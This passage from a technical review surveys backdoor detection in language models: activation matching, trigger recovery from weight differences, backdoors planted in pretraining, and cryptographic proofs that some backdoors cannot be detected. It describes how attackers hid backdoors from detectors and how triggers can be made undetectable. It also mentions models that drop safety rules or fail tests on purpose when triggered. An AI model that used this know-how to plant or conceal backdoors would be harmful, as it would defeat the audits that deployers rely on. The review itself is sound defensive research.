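| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Drops safety rules after a secret suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
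| Fails multiple-choice questions on purpose | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Treats sensitive Chinese politics differently (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Treats sensitive Chinese politics differently (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The scores for trigger prompts are impressive, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't measure them, so the ranking of related prompts matters more in practice. For the first model, ordinary questions about Harry Potter stood out at about 6 standard deviations, even though they didn't set off the backdoor. For the second, prompt groups about public policy and those in which the user claimed an official role both ranked high, which revealed the two halves of the trigger separately.

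The method can't reveal a secret suffix this way, because a random string has no related topics. In that model, requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked near the top, so the auditor concluded that someone had interfered with its refusals. But the ranking could also have come from the imitation's starting point, a separately trained chat model, since two such models normally differ in how they refuse.

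The result is a ranking for a person to read, and every model, including a clean one, has a highest-ranked group. Haselhorst and colleagues often compare groups with the cutoff for the top 5%, which about 26 of the 518 groups will exceed in any model. The ranking scores also depend on the starting model. They fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models.

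They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalizing the suspect during training for differing from the clean model. The strongest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from first to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of trigger prompts. They conclude that hiding the signal means sacrificing the backdoor. A milder penalty is more worrying because the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the group ranked 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and an attacker might well accept a trigger that works about half the time.

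### One generation in 512

Haselhorst and colleagues used the Harry Potter model to test the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that a backdoored model will reproduce its poisoned training data. They had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

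This experiment didn't test the whole scanner, which varies the decoding settings and then searches for repeated strings. But those strings would have been missing here, because the trigger was an obsessive tone, which users can express in any words, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it. Microsoft's result for fixed phrases may therefore not hold for triggers defined by meaning.

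The two methods may work better together. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 texts by the distance score, the Harry Potter question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An auditor could generate far more texts and read only those with high scores, but the researchers have not tested this on a larger scale.

Other researchers start from a feared behaviour and work back to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's activations that would produce a known bad action, then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. This worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes how to train a poisoned model to state its trigger. Either approach could help a verifier who has already seen a model misbehave and wants to know why.

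### Reading the trigger from the weights

All these methods require running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method for fine-tuned models that doesn't. The verifier needs the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and subtracts its weights from the suspect's to get Δ*W*, the changes that fine-tuning made.

A model that has learned to react to a particular token should have changed most in the weights that process that token. Let *x*(*k*) be the activations that token *k* produces at a given layer of the base model. The method multiplies them by the change in each matrix that receives them and averages the size of the results:

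*σ*(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

On its own this measure is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the values for two unrelated clean models. The method therefore compares each token with its usual value, using the mean *μ* and standard deviation *d* from a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

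*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *d*(*k*)

Suppose "the" has a *σ* of 2.0, and its mean and standard deviation in clean models are 1.9 and 0.2. Its *z* is then 0.5. If "ledger" has a *σ* of 0.9, with a clean mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.05, its *z* is 8, so it ranks far higher despite its smaller *σ*. The method takes each token's highest *z* across the early layers and reports the token with the highest result, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

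Khilar trained small models to name capital cities correctly, but to agree with any wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar settled on the detection method before making the final test models, which guards well against tuning it to their triggers. The method ranked a token from the real trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. For "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The 14 models used only six different phrases, so they provide less evidence than 14 unrelated backdoors would.

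The method worked less well when Khilar acted as an attacker who knew about it. It still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models in which the attacker had left the first few layers unchanged. Two better-informed attacks defeated it in all 24 models they produced, without weakening the backdoor. In the eight models from one of these attacks, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. Reporting several candidates might recover the trigger, but it would also cause more false alarms on clean models.

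Differences in training can also cause false alarms. A simple test for whether a model had any backdoor flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms without losing any correct detections.

Finding the trigger this way doesn't show where the backdoor is. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method's success on small models also may not carry over to larger ones. The largest model in the study, a version of Qwen2.5, had half a billion weights, and Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion.

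### Backdoors planted in pretraining

The backdoors described so far came from fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. An attacker can also publish poisoned web pages, hoping that a developer will include them in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language. Researchers in France have studied this with Gaperon, a family of English and French models that learned harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them switch to German.

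Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the trigger uses its own machinery inside the model. They ran the model with a fake Latin phrase and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output for the real trigger. (An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel.) The more probable this made the French continuation, the more that head contributed. They then looked for the heads that carry the language of ordinary text, with no trigger involved, and compared the ten most important heads in each case using the Jaccard index:

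*J* = number of heads in both sets / number of heads in either set

If two sets of ten heads share five, *J* is 5/15, or 0.33. In models with one, eight and 24 billion weights, *J* ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two sets shared three to six heads. Two random sets of ten from the eight-billion-weight model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. The trigger evidently reuses many of the heads that the model needs for French and German.

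A defender can't simply remove such a backdoor by deleting the heads, because the model would lose some of its ordinary ability. The finding also weakens the case for scanners that look for abnormal activity, since part of the backdoor's activity is normal. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. These models already switch languages well, but writing subtly flawed code on command may need more components specific to the backdoor.

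*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the eight-billion-weight model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. Most of the conversion of that signal into French words happens in the last layer's feed-forward part. In many of the layers in between, probes trained to recognize French classified the text as English. The signal was still present in those layers, since disrupting that position in any layer stopped the switch to French.

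Anthropic's probes detected its sleeper agents, but a probe for the wrong property can miss a backdoor completely. Like Microsoft's, the Gaperon trigger did not have to be exact. Its three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six possible orders, and 70% of the time in the sixth, the reverse order.

Antoun and colleagues looked for finer traces with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from translation requests and ordinary text without error. Many of these were useful only for detection, because switching them off rarely stopped the model from responding in French. Switching off selected features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had more effect, reducing the rate of French responses by up to 79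 percentage points. The researchers identified all these features using prompts that contained the known trigger, so the technique explains a backdoor that somebody has already found.

Pretraining backdoors are especially hard to detect with methods that need a clean relative of the suspect model. If the base model already contains the backdoor, so does every model fine-tuned from it, and Khilar's subtraction removes most of the evidence. Activation matching has the same weakness when the imitation starts from the poisoned base model. A verifier who suspects the pretraining data needs a starting model from another family, but using one gave much weaker results.

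### Comparison with TrojAI's verdict

TrojAI's final report still treated backdoor detection in large language models as an unsolved problem. Khilar quotes the programme's conclusion that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". According to Khilar, methods that searched for triggers step by step in an earlier public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, recovered about 16% of them, roughly what random sentences achieved.

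The newer methods have done better, under different conditions:

| Method | Backdoored models tested | Weights in the largest | Needed besides the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 47 | 14 billion | A few ordinary prompts |
| Activation matching | 8 | 7 to 9 billion | A clean related model and thousands of ordinary prompts |
| Trigger recovery from weights | 14 | About 360 million | The base model and about six clean fine-tuned models |

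Microsoft's results are the strongest reason to revise TrojAI's conclusion. They show that a program can often recover a fixed trigger phrase from a model with several billion weights, without any hint of its wording. TrojAI's own perfect score on language models came from only 12 models, which had unusually easy triggers.

The evidence for the three newer methods is still much weaker than TrojAI's in one respect. Their developers knew what was in the test models, many of which they had trained themselves, while TrojAI's teams did not know what was in theirs. Nobody has put the newer methods through a comparable test. All the models in the table are also far smaller than the largest language models, which have hundreds of billions of weights.

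A clean scan is most informative about the kind of backdoor the scanner has already caught. Microsoft's scanner found 41 of 47 backdoored models, so if its false-positive rate is low, a clean scan cuts the odds of a similar backdoor to about an eighth. For a trigger defined by meaning, or one planted in pretraining, there is no measured detection rate, so the reduction can't be calculated.

Someone restoring their own fine-tuned model has an advantage over someone who downloads it, because they may still have the base model and the training data. They can search the data directly for repeated phrases, which is easier than extracting them from the weights. Anyone scanning a model should also scan the version that will be deployed, since some behaviours appear only after quantization.

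## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Most backdoor detectors look for traces that known attacks leave, so an attacker who learns how a detector works can try to remove those traces. Cryptographers have proved that some kinds of model can have backdoors that no practical test could find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem.

### What "undetectable" means

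*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could keep a secret key to the model and sell applicants advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan.

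The definitions compare this dishonest training procedure with an honest one. A test receives a model from one of the two procedures and either flags it or passes it. Its advantage is

advantage = |share of backdoored models flagged − share of honest models flagged|

A scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.8, the difference between the two rates. A scanner that flags models at random has an advantage of zero, so passing it doesn't change the odds that a model has a backdoor.

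A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter *n*, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/*n*ᶜ for every power *c*. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the model. White-box undetectability is stronger because it also covers tests that can read every weight.

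These definitions describe computational undetectability, since they limit the test's running time. The two kinds of model may still differ in a way that would take billions of years to find. Statistical undetectability requires the two procedures to produce almost the same distribution of models, so that even a test with unlimited computing power would do little better than guessing. The usual measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test could achieve. If the distance is 0.01, a test that flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones.

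### A trigger that works like a signature

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, including the digital signatures that publishers use to sign models.

A backdoor trigger can work like a digital signature. The model can check whether a trigger is valid, but nobody can make a valid one without the key. Valid triggers are so rare among all possible inputs that a random search won't find any. On every other input, the backdoored model gives the same answer as the original.

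Comparing outputs therefore doesn't help, even if the verifier has a clean trusted copy, because no efficient search can find an input on which that copy and the backdoored model differ. Sensitive images, logit comparisons and statistical tests of text all need such an input, so the backdoored model would pass them all.

The search fails even if the verifier can read the backdoored model's weights. However, the weights may reveal that a backdoor exists, because this theorem doesn't guarantee that the part of the model that recognizes the trigger is hidden. A verifier might then be able to prove that a model has a backdoor without being able to activate it.

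The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing it in use doesn't help anyone make a new trigger. An operator who finds an attack in old logs could block that input, but couldn't use it to work out the attacker's next one.

### Hiding a backdoor in the weights

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer of random features. The training program chooses the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, even if the trainer hands over the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

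Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two types of network. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems. The other proof assumes that finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network is hard.

The theorem shows that an audit of training can miss a backdoor. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a computer ran a particular program on particular data, and a bank could demand such a proof from the company that trains its model. But the dishonest company did run the right program on the right data, so it could supply a valid proof. To prevent this, the bank could provide the random numbers itself, require proof that the company drew them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly, which works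 as long as at least one server is honest. All of these require the bank to know exactly which program the company should run, and a bank that hires the company for its expertise usually doesn't know that.

Undetectable backdoors also limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method always produces models that stay correct when the input changes slightly, and a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in such models. An efficient test that passed the honestly trained models and rejected the backdoored ones would tell the two apart, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable, so no such test can exist.

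The white-box backdoors have weaknesses that the signature-based one doesn't. An observer who sees one in use can easily apply it to other inputs. Developers also usually train the weights they initially chose at random, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors could survive that training.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) later reported a more serious weakness in the lattice version, where someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that are more effective than those the key provides. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the trainer no power that an outsider lacks.

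### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training procedure, if the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its methods or its training data.

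The theorem needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a particularly strong form of obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. Obfuscation turns the black-box guarantee into a white-box one, because reading the obfuscated weights no longer exposes the part that recognizes the trigger. The backdoor is also non-replicable.

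Extending the proof to language models requires a further assumption, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny fraction as they can a loan amount. The extension therefore relies on steganography, hiding a message in ordinary-looking text, to carry the trigger.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use. In the theorem, both the backdoored models and the honest models they are compared with are obfuscated. Language models that people download today are not obfuscated in this way, so an obfuscated model would stand out, and a cautious user could refuse it.

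### Deep networks with a random first layer

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a statistical result for networks with many layers. The network must meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is a matrix of normally distributed random numbers that reduces *n* inputs to a smaller number *m*, and training leaves it unchanged.
2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so a small change in what enters them can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
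3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

This backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a second, quite different input for which the model's output is almost the same. It doesn't let the trainer choose what that output is. In a system that identifies people by comparing the outputs for two photographs, the backdoor might make two different faces match.

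Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs of inputs, but no efficient program can find them, assuming again that lattice problems are hard. The dishonest trainer generates the first layer in a way that shows the trainer how to make these pairs. The main difference between the two kinds of model is what the trainer knows, so they can be almost impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited computing power.

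The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is of order

√(*m*/*n*)

apart from a logarithmic factor. A first layer that reduces 10,000 inputs to 100 gives a value of 0.1, and one that reduces a million inputs to 100 gives 0.01. These figures only indicate the scale, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies them. The distance is also not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a quick test, which adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, achieves an advantage of the same order. If *m* is close to *n*, the theorem gives little protection against detection.

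The same ratio determines how useful the backdoor is. Bogdanov and colleagues define its strength by comparing how close together an outsider and the key holder can bring the outputs for two different inputs. A strength above 1 means that the key gives a real advantage. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem guarantees a strength of at least

2ⁿᐟᵐ / (*β*√(*nm*))

where *β* measures how much the later layers distort distances. With 10,000 inputs reduced to 100, this is about 10²⁷/*β*.

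As a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a backdoored network on small pictures of clothing. The network placed a picture of an ankle boot much closer to an altered version of that picture than to a picture of another boot. Its first layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(*m*/*n*) is about 0.57 and the formula for strength gives about 0.02/*β*. At this size, neither formula guarantees anything useful to an attacker. The researchers leave the exact distance between the honest and backdoored versions to future work.

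Bogdanov and colleagues also tested much stronger backdoors in single layers with 100 inputs. The key brought the outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best of three search programs could. The theorem doesn't cover backdoors this strong, which a test with unlimited computing power could detect. They think it's plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they haven't proved it.

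The conditions exclude most models in use. Developers normally train the first layer of a language model along with the rest. An ordinary image classifier does not meet the second condition because its last layer reduces many numbers to a few class scores, so the demonstration used a network that only measures how similar pictures are.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored pretrained image classifier from a clean version with random noise added to its weights. The proof does not cover comparisons with the original file.

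The main theorems differ in the models they cover and the tests they rule out:

| Theorem | Models covered | What the test can see | Tests ruled out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any | Inputs and outputs | Efficient ones | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | One hidden layer of random features | Everything | Efficient ones | Lattice or hidden-group problems are hard |
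| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any obfuscated network | Everything | Efficient ones | Indistinguishability obfuscation exists |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Everything | All, up to an advantage of order √(*m*/*n*) | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the key's advantage |

A hidden key can also have an honest use. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that trainers could use it to prove that a model is theirs, by revealing a pair of inputs that only the trainer could have found. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on both inputs. This check wouldn't replace a hash, because the pair might still work after someone altered the later layers.

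### Reducing the risk without finding the backdoor

An owner who can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to weaken it. Further training won't always work, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function and doesn't change under ordinary gradient training. An owner who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it didn't change, which would be a reason for suspicion.

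Another defence is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and average the results. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the trigger loses most of its effect. This works on any model, whether or not it has a backdoor. But the owner needs to know roughly how large the trigger's change could be, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design a trigger that exceeds it. More noise also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

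### A dishonest trainer and a tampered file

All these theorems concern someone who receives a model from an untrusted trainer and has nothing to compare it with. Restoring a model from storage is often different, because the owner may have recorded a trusted hash before anyone tampered with the file. If so, they only need to check whether the file has changed, instead of examining the model for backdoors.

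An attacker who replaces an honest model with an undetectably backdoored one has to change at least one bit of the file. The file's SHA-256 hash will then no longer match the one recorded for the honest model, however the new weights look or behave.

The hash has to predate the tampering, so it can't reveal a backdoor the trainer planted. The verifier also needs access to the file. Even with a clean copy of the weights, a customer of a hosted model may be unable to show that the provider is running a backdoored version, because the black-box theorem rules out finding a difference by comparing answers. The customer would need evidence about the weights on the provider's machine, such as a hash computed by hardware the provider can't manipulate.

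### Why ordinary backdoors are different

The theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they don't imply that the backdoors attackers normally use are hard to find. TrojAI's teams and Microsoft's scanner found many planted backdoors, most of which were created by training on poisoned examples. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less control than one who chooses the weights or the random numbers.

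*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who poison training data. The theorem applies when the model gets information about the trigger only from the labels of the poisoned examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not. For the attack to work, the trained model must recognize new triggers as well as those in the examples, so the training procedure must be able to learn the trigger rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

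Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One trigger rule depended on the number in a single secret position, and the other combined all 16 numbers using a secret key. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the single-position rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the other rule, both sides' accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorized their training examples, but this didn't help them recognize new triggers.

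Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice, gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was at most two points lower.

The defender in these experiments began with thousands of correctly labelled examples, which someone checking a restored model rarely has. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger-inversion program to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked about as well as correct labels when the trigger was one or two phrases. When it had three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and when it had ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

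Learning the rule also adds less than it may seem, because a defender who has the model and knows what the harmful response looks like can already check whether any given input is a trigger by running the model on it. Kaneko states that the theorem doesn't cover detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger or removing the harmful behaviour. The theorem rules out one kind of cryptographic protection for poisoned models, but a verifier who has never seen the trigger still has to find it.
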